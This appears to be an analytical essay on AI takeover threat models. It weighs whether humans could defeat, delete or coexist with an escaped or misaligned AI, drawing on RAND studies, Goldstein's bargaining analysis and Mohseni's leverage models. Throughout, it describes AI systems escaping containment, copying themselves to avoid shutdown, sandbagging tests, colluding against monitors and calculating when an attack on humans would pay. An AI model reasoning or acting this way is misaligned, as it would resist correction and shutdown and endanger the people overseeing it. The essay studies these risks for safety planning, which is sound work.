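| Exponent m | R | AI wins | Draw | Humans win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The exponent has to be very low to protect humans from so large a lead. The view is more plausible if people also limit the AI's access to resources such as laboratories, money and weapons, because a system without any of these has little strength, however capable it is.

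The book's fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, reaches biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus similarly argues that tighter security at the AI company or the laboratories might have stopped Sable.

The main reply is that people will hand AI the power themselves. Kalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to remove many obstacles to the spread of AI. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow in fields where safety matters, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology did.

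Informed people disagree widely about how decisive superintelligence would be, even with a state behind it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much power that no other country could constrain it. A commenter puts the chance below 10%, mainly because it is very hard to reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

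### What it would take to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied a narrower question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers asked whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They examined three routes:

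- Nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Launching all of them would be a catastrophe, but would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild.
- Pandemics. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
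- Heating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough. Much more potent gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI arranged their manufacture on an industrial scale and hid this from international monitors.

The hypothesis held up only for nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as concluding that they could not rule out the pandemic scenario and that deliberate heating was "a true extinction threat", though they found it unclear how AI would help cause it. They also considered an attacker using several methods together, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone.

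The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things for any of these plans: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Without the last, killing everyone would shut down the power stations and data centres the AI depends on. An AI that still needs human workers can therefore ruin both sides, but it cannot wipe out humanity and survive.

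Dispersal helps humans most against an attack that happens only once. Suppose humans survive in 1,000 isolated communities, and an AI has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the AI has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. If it can attack the survivors again with the same chance of success against each, its chance of destroying every community rises to 99.9%. Whether anything stops the AI from returning therefore matters more than how lethal its first attack is.

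### Killing, disempowering and winning a war

An AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone, which is the hardest way to win. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) makes this its main objection to RAND's study. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. A conqueror needs to show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Once an AI is in control, it can take as long as it likes to decide what happens to the population.

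Three outcomes that people often call "losing to AI" are quite different:

| Outcome | What the AI has to do | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wins a war | Break organised resistance for now | Most of their population and a chance to fight again |
| The AI disempowers everyone | Stop any group of humans from ever contesting its control | Whatever the AI allows them |
| The AI kills everyone | Reach the last community that could sustain itself | Nothing |

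Disempowerment and extinction are both decisive results, but winning a war may not be. RAND's findings concern extinction, so they are weak evidence about disempowerment. If a pandemic killed 99.99% of people, the outcome would be a partial standoff only if the survivors could defend some territory or resources.

The Dutch example also has limits. The figure of 0.01% leaves out the Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting before the surrender. The German occupation ended after five years because other countries were still at war with Germany, so Germany's victory did not disempower the Dutch for good. If an AI defeated all of humanity, no unoccupied country would be left to liberate anyone.

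Disempowerment might not require fighting. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs through social and traditional media, or steal money and hire people to carry out its plans. Contest formulas are of little use in such a case because the weaker side does not know it should be making an effort.

### What human defences could change

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a more detailed account of how humans could avoid defeat. He criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In its pessimistic ending, the leading AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes immensely powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the scenario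 includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

He thinks better air in buildings could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, and his overall estimate is 10 to 20. He considers this enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a twentyfold cut would bring that number below one and stop the disease, but a tenfold cut would not. An attacker could also design a disease that spreads more easily than measles.

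Buterin is similarly hopeful about computer security, because developers with good AI tools could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. Against manipulation, he wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He makes the success of all these defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
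- The AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The AI does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

The conditions keep the fronts in the several-fronts formula independent. If humans defend 20 independent zones and an AI has a 95% chance of overcoming each, it has only a 36% chance of overcoming them all. If every zone uses the same software and the AI finds a flaw in it, the 20 fronts become one, and its chance of overcoming them all rises to 95%.

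Buterin wants to make an attack likely enough to fail, at least in part, that an AI with a strong position would not risk it. He does not expect humans to win a war with AI outright. Suppose full control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attack 0, and its present position 0.6. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. The deterrent is much weaker against an AI that expects humans to shut it down, because its present position is worth almost nothing to it.

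Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack. His main objection is that in his scenario only the misaligned AIs are good enough to design the defences, and they could neglect the ones that mattered while conspicuously building the rest. Tom Davidson suggests in the discussion that human experts could list the best defences themselves and treat any that the AI had left out as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that the people in charge would agree on what such an omission meant.

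They also disagree about how much a lead is worth. Kokotajlo fears that defenders who are six months behind would lose, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson thinks six months may not matter much, because building physical infrastructure takes years. The dispute is partly about how quickly strength grows. With a victory margin of 3, a six-month lead has these effects:

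| Strength doubles every | R after a six-month lead | Leader wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 64 | 96% | 4% |
| Two months | 8 | 73% | 23% |
| Two years | 1.2 | 28% | 50% |

The top rows fit a contest between AIs that depends on software, such as hacking, and the bottom row fits one that depends on factories, filters and drones. An AI that can win through software alone does not have to wait for factories.

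Having several separate AI developers might not help humanity. Lukas Finnveden argues in the same discussion that several misaligned superintelligences would be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another participant suggests that one of them might ally with humans in return for most of the future's resources. Thane Ruthenis replies that humans could not enforce or verify such a deal. Yudkowsky objects that defences seldom arrive in time, and asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage before these became a problem. Kokotajlo accepts that events would probably be less tidy than in his scenario and could include "a messy war", but still expects the AI to have the stronger position.

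Another proposal is to protect the most important targets directly. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure against a superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect people from a government or company that used an obedient superintelligence to take over. In the models, hardening increases the share g of situations that humans can hold. But attackers choose their targets, so protecting a few systems well is of limited use if the AI can win by attacking others.

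### Whether humans could finish an AI that has spread

Humans would also have trouble eliminating the last of their opponents, because an AI is software that can run in many places at once. Vox reported that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown could quickly copy itself to every server it had access to.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He considers three options:

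| Option | Purpose | Main costs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics that the AI runs on | Damage to power and communications that humans need, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield electronics, and nobody can predict the effect reliably |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services | Too many alternative routes, many of them outside American control |
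| Specialised AI tools | Compete with the AI for computers, or find and delete it | The tools could themselves get out of control | Nobody has built them, and a capable AI might defeat them |

An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without the internet to coordinate. Vermeer thinks the AI tools are relatively more likely to work. Their operators could give them whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a tool that can beat a rogue AI may need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention is essential and governments should plan together before a crisis.

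Vermeer's result is weaker evidence than a finding that humans could not win, because the analysis deliberately excludes deterrence, bargaining with the AI, and local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Many governments acting together could do more than one acting alone. Large models also need specialised chips, which limits the number of places where a full copy can run.

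People would also have to recognise that they were fighting AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that wrongly suspects a foreign rival may spend the first days preparing for a conflict with that country.

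A near-complete victory is much less decisive against software than against people, because software can recover faster. If humans delete all but one in 10,000 copies of an AI, and the number then doubles every week, it returns to its old level in about 13 weeks. If an AI kills all but one in 10,000 humans, and the population then grows by 2% a year, close to the fastest it has ever grown, recovery takes about 465 years. Humans would therefore need to delete nearly every copy, or keep control of the chips on which new copies could run. An AI that had killed nearly all humans would have centuries to find the survivors before the population recovered.

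### An AI that is still in its data centre

Humans are in a much stronger position while an AI runs only on computers that its developer controls. If the developer can stop any job within a minute of a halt order, the human side's decisive rate is very high, because the developer needs only to decide to switch the machines off.

The decision to halt an AI system can come too late. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's most powerful models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and roamed the internet for four days. Being able to halt a job within a minute is of little use if nobody notices an escape for days. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies are building kill switches, but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system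 designed to evade them.

A halt order also requires someone who wants to give it. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the company that built the AI and the American government both trust it, so it has no need to escape. Each developer can halt only its own systems, not a copy on someone else's servers or a rival company's model.

### Who can finish whom

Putting the two directions together gives four combinations:

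| | Humans can finish the AI | Humans cannot finish the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI can finish humans** | Each side has reason to strike first | The AI decides the outcome |
| **The AI cannot finish humans** | Humans decide the outcome | A standoff is possible |

If only one side can finish the other, the weaker side survives for as long as the stronger one allows. An AI might leave humans alone because it has no use for their land, and humans might leave a dangerous AI running because it is profitable. Neither arrangement is a standoff, because the stronger side could finish the other at any time.

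If each side can finish the other, waiting is dangerous. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time. A side that expects an attack then has a 90% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 10% chance if it waits. Peace can last if each side could still destroy the other after being hit, as in the nuclear deadlock of the Cold War. But then neither side can win and keep its gains, so this case belongs with those in which neither can finish the other.

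A lasting standoff requires that neither side can finish the other, which is less likely than either side alone being unable to do so. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI cannot finish humans and a 50% chance that humans cannot finish the AI. If the two were independent, the chance of a standoff would be 30%. But an AI that is good at escaping deletion is probably also good at attacking, so if humans cannot finish the AI, the AI is more likely to be able to finish them. The chance of a standoff would then be between 10% and 30%.

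The clearest candidate for a standoff is an AI that has spread too widely for humans to delete but still needs them to run its power stations and make its chips. Killing those workers would destroy the AI too, but it could still disempower humans if it could make them keep working.

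## Whether a standoff between AI systems and humans could last

If people cannot delete an AI that still depends on them, the two sides are in a partial standoff. Both will look for a way to end it, and it will last only until one side finds one.

### What each side would hold

Computing power is probably the easiest thing for an AI to hold, because the AI could run on hacked or rented servers in dozens of countries. The police could seize any one of these servers, but seizing all of them at once would be far harder. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations in space. Cutting the internet's physical links would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

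Governments would put up with such an AI if removing it cost more than living with it. Suppose its thefts and sabotage cost the world $100 billion a year. At a 5% interest rate, losing that much every year forever is equivalent to paying $2 trillion today, so shutting down the internet to remove the AI is not worth it if the shutdown costs $3 trillion. If the damage grows by 3% a year, the equivalent rises to $5 trillion and the shutdown is worth it. An AI that keeps its holdings small is therefore less likely to be removed than one whose holdings visibly grow.

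An AI could also hold money and pay people who do not know who employs them. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) imagines AI-run corporations that protect the interests of AI systems and eventually rival states.

Territory would be harder for AI systems to get. In RAND's rogue-AI exercise, the agents begin taking over factories about a week after their first attack. Goldstein suggests that a civil war in a weak country could end with an AI state.

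No standoff between AI systems and humans exists yet. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers and broken out of their own, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes full escape as still hypothetical.

### Why Goldstein expects war

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Together they could threaten a state with cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones. They would not need a government at first. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money for research, and later fund police forces and collect taxes. Even without taking these steps, they could fight a guerrilla war inside human states.

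He uses Fearon's bargaining model, which compares war with a negotiated split. In his version, one side always wins the war, so a standoff is not a possible outcome. But a standoff lasts only while both sides prefer it to attacking, so whatever prevents a bargain at the start can also end a standoff later.

One obstacle to a lasting standoff is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, into a chance of victory. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and wars between humans are a poor guide because some weapons that kill people, such as nerve agents, do not damage data centres. The two sides might still agree on the odds if they were equally unsure, but Goldstein doubts they would, because AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently, and because many people will assume that AI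 can only ever be a docile tool. People who assume this see no need to bargain. A long standoff might reduce the disagreement, since both sides would learn something about their strength from each failed attack.

A shift in power could also end a standoff. A side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to attack while it can, and the rising side may strike first to prevent such an attack. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. He expects AI systems to keep getting stronger, because they improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous, since rational sides can often renegotiate when power shifts gradually.

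Some concessions would shift power and so change the terms of the next bargain. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker at once, while people who let an AI improve itself soon face a stronger opponent.

Goldstein's third worry is that a war would have no natural limits. Human enemies often stop at focal points, which are obvious lines that each expects the other to respect, such as a border or the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore the better choice for a side only if the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

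Focal points usually need some symmetry, and there may be little between AI systems and humans. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people could not offer to spare its cities if it spares theirs. Its data centres may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people nearby. Distance also gives little protection. An army gets weaker the farther it operates from home, but Goldstein sees no equivalent for AI.

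### His remedies

To address disagreement, Goldstein wants better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do. RAND's exercises are a small start on the war games. The players faced AI agents that did not communicate and had unknown motives, so they asked for a way to understand what a rogue AI might want.

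Against power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.

To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AIs, giving AIs bodies, and assigning them a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing price lists. The lists would match each human city with a particular computing cluster, so that both sides would know what they would lose by attacking.

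Other proposals would make peace more valuable or AI rebellion harder. People could trade with AIs and give them property rights, include them in democracies, vary their designs to make it harder for them to coordinate, and tie each one to an existing country.

Some of these remedies would undo others. An AI state would have a clear border, but it would give AIs the common government that varied designs and national loyalties are supposed to prevent. If the state had its own power stations and factories, it would need people less. A cap on growth would do the most to prolong a standoff, but it is hard to enforce on an AI that already runs on servers nobody controls.

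### When one side is vastly stronger

Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. He writes that strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

His bargaining model shows why this matters. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the prize, any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both than fighting. If the AI wins 99% of the time and war destroys 0.1%, the AI demands at least 98.9% and people can concede at most 99.0%. The range of acceptable deals is then only about 0.1 percentage points wide, so either side would lose very little by fighting instead of making a deal.

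The argument assumes that the weaker side cannot keep the stronger side's potential losses high. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures those losses against what the AI can produce. If people can destroy 100 units of output, they threaten half the output of an AI that produces 200 units but only 1% of the output of one that produces 10,000. So a fixed threat weakens as the AI grows, but a threat that grows with it, such as control over its whole electricity supply, does not.

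People leave most ant-hills alone because they don't want the land. Mohseni accepts that an AI could likewise leave people alone if it wanted nothing they have. But an AI whose goals can always use more resources would want what people have, and could take it without a war by outbidding them for land and energy.

Goldstein's analysis therefore covers a limited period. If it applies until the AI is ten times as strong as humans, and the AI starts out equal to humans and doubles its relative strength every six months, the period lasts about 20 months.

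### Growth and defence

If AI grows faster than human defences, the standoff tends to end, and how soon depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose the AI's strength doubles every year, the sides start out equal, and a win requires a victory margin of 3. The time until the AI would have a 90% chance of winning a single contest is:

| Human defences grow each year by | Years until the AI has a 90% chance |
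|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 90% | 64 |
| 100% | never |

Defences that grow almost as fast as the threat buy decades, so small differences in growth rates matter a great deal.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about detection, and it is discouraging. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to notice a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. Many players in RAND's exercises thought that existing tools would be insufficient and that an effective response to such a widespread AI might be nearly impossible. They were judging a scenario whose designers had decided how far the AI spread.

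People may also not know how far behind they are. If they halt any AI that looks too capable, every capable AI has a reason to underperform on tests, including a well-behaved one that values continuing to operate. In Mohseni's model, an AI hides its ability when it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of going undetected. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch nine in ten of the AIs that hide, an AI gains by hiding whenever it loses less than 10 by doing so. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on such tests. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

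### Replacing losses

A standoff can last through continual fighting if the AI replaces the machines that people clean or seize. Suppose that each month people clean 10% of the AI's machines, while it takes over new ones equal to 12% of those it holds, as long as vulnerable machines are plentiful. As they run out, its growth slows, and it ends up holding one sixth of all vulnerable machines (1 − 10/12). If people clean more than 12% a month, it eventually loses them all. Repairing vulnerable machines also reduces the number it holds, because its one-sixth share is then of a smaller total.

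In this example, a slightly better cleaning rate turns a permanent standoff into a human victory. Nobody knows the real rates, since no AI has fully escaped.

Hacked machines are a limited supply, however. An AI that wants to keep growing also needs new chips, and so far people make them.

### Whether the AI still needs people

An AI's dependence on people prolongs a standoff. Mohseni models how long that dependence protects people from an AI that does not care about them. In this model, people's leverage is the share of its output that the AI would lose without them, plus the share they could destroy if bargaining failed. People can be as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources needed to keep them that well off.

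Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive, so that people need 20% of them to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 60% of its output without people, and people could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 70% and a deal that gives them the 20% is possible. If those figures fall to 5% each, their leverage is 10%, and the AI would rather fight than accept such a deal.

Even an AI that depends on human labor may give people little in return. If it has enough bargaining power, it gives them only what keeps them working. Mohseni compares these workers to US horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

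As Mohseni acknowledges, the model assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. New tasks for people might keep appearing. The model also measures living standards, but people who are poorer than they were before AI may still be able to defend what they have. A standoff could therefore outlast the period in which both sides gain from it.

For now, AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Mohseni recommends tracking this dependence as well as capability, because robots that could build and run the whole supply chain would remove the main reason for an AI to hold back.

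### Whether people hold together

Divisions among people shorten a standoff, or let the AI win it without fighting. In RAND's four exercises, players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was to blame, but doing so would have ruled out the Chinese help they needed against a rogue AI. An AI could exploit this by hiding its identity.

An AI system could play suppliers off against each other. In Mohseni's model, if several similar groups can each provide what the AI needs, competition drives the price down until each group gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere keeps its leverage, but everyone else then depends on how that group treats them. To keep their bargaining position, humans therefore need a coalition that jointly controls chips or electricity, but a member can gain by secretly selling to the AI.

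People could use AI systems of their own to watch for misaligned ones, but this works only while most of the watchers are reliable. Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything, but monitors catch 80% of misaligned AIs and take half of what they have. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, misaligned ones die out when they make up less than half of it and take over when they make up more. If the detection rate falls to 50%, misaligned AIs take over once they exceed 20% of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch.

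### What a draw is worth to each side

What a draw is worth to an AI depends largely on how likely people are to shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when attacking pays. The AI earns 1 in each period, gives each later period 1% less weight, and risks a shutdown in every period until it has taken over. Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. The last column drops that assumption, and supposes instead that an attack costs nothing but that a failed one leads to shutdown:

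| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of not attacking | An attack that always succeeds pays if it costs less than | An attack that can fail pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 0% | 100 | never pays | never pays |

Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by attacking, because people who foresee the attack will try to shut it down first. In a standoff, though, people cannot shut it down, so a self-protective AI faces little risk and has less reason to attack, even though this may be the situation that worries people most.

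An AI that wants more resources has a motive to attack even when it faces no risk of shutdown. Saklakov's model leaves out this motive because a takeover brings the AI only safety, and it earns the same amount afterwards. If a takeover would double its earnings, an attack with small losses would leave it better off.

Whether a standoff could last depends heavily on whether the AI's wants have a limit. An AI that gets 90% of the satisfaction it could ever have from 1% of all resources would prefer a guaranteed 1% to an 80% chance of everything. An AI that values every unit equally would need a guaranteed share of at least 80% to give up that chance. Nobody knows which kind future systems will be.

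People also differ in how much they value a draw. A government that thinks any rogue AI will eventually kill everyone places almost no value on a draw and will accept enormous damage to end it, while one that compares the AI to organised crime may tolerate the standoff for decades.

### Delay or breathing space

On one view, if one side is growing, a draw only postpones the result. Mohseni's argument supports this, since human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable and independent. If people can still halt AI progress, they have a reason to do it early. Suppose they now get 50 units out of 100, and letting the AI grow would raise the total to 300 but leave them with 20. They would halt progress, and the extra 200 units would be lost. A promise to leave them 100 would be better for both sides, but the AI would later be strong enough to break it.

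The other view is that a draw gives people time to build defences and reach agreements. RAND's players wanted backup communications, physical shutdown switches in robots and a plan for finding compromised machines, none of which a government can create in the week between the first attack and the second meeting. Mohseni also thinks leverage gives people time to learn how to verify an AI's goals and hold it to commitments.

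Both views can be right about the same standoff. The time is valuable only if people use it to slow the AI's growth or to catch up, and the first year is worth more than the tenth because people have the most leverage early on. Verma's concern about detection suggests that the first view better fits the default case. The second view would fit better if the AI had stopped growing, perhaps for lack of chips.

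### Deals with AI systems

Most proposals for agreements concern AIs that are still too weak for a standoff. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests compensating misaligned AIs for helping to make later, more dangerous AIs safe. (A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers.) An AI with a 5% chance of taking over, which expects to be shut down otherwise, should prefer a guaranteed payment worth more than 5% of what it would gain by taking over. If its chance is 60%, the payment must be worth more than 60%. One author's summary, published under the same title, accepts that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse.

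Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes paying an AI with money or computing power if it does its job in good faith or turns itself in. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that developers should explain the situation to AIs and offer them alternatives to working for the company. A commenter on the deals proposal thinks the case for such deals is extremely strong if some schemers have limited wants, because they would be very cheap to buy off.

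The main objection is that neither side can trust the other. An AI that doubts a promise wants more in return, so if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep the promise, the 5% becomes 10%. It has reason to doubt, because researchers often deceive AIs in tests. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies announce a special phrase, use it only when they are telling the truth, and compensate AIs that suffer as a result of helping. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that neither has to rely on long-term promises.

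*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make credible commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, an AI that can prove it will keep a truce can also prove that it will shut down a power grid unless people pay.

In a standoff, each side has some means of enforcing a truce, because a betrayed side survives to retaliate. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises models in which each player gets a single turn and can only attack or surrender. Suppose instead that a truce gives each side 3 units a year, while a side that breaks it gets 5 units that year and 1 every year after. Each side keeps the truce if it gives next year's gains at least half the weight of this year's. The same paper is pessimistic about present conditions, noting that even developers cannot read an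 AI's goals, and that AIs have no reason to believe people care about their welfare and no way to deal with people who break an agreement.

People can also deter an AI with punishment only if punishing it is worth the cost to them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that needs zinc and can either buy it or steal it. If the theft costs people 100 and punishing the AI costs them 30, they will punish a theft, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishment costs 150, they won't, so the AI steals it. In a standoff, retaking what the AI holds costs people too much, so they would need some other punishment, such as cutting off its supplies.

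Legal rights for AIs might help a standoff last. Salib and Goldstein proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides would profit from repeated trade. However, they set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Mohseni makes the same objection to legal rights in general, since they support trade only while it is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules.

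An early agreement might do better. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which major powers such as the United States and China agree to share resources while neither knows which will dominate. Two sides with an even chance of getting everything may both prefer a guaranteed half. An AI unsure of winning might accept such terms for the same reason, but something would have to hold it to them after it became the stronger side. Mohseni argues that this would be either another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.
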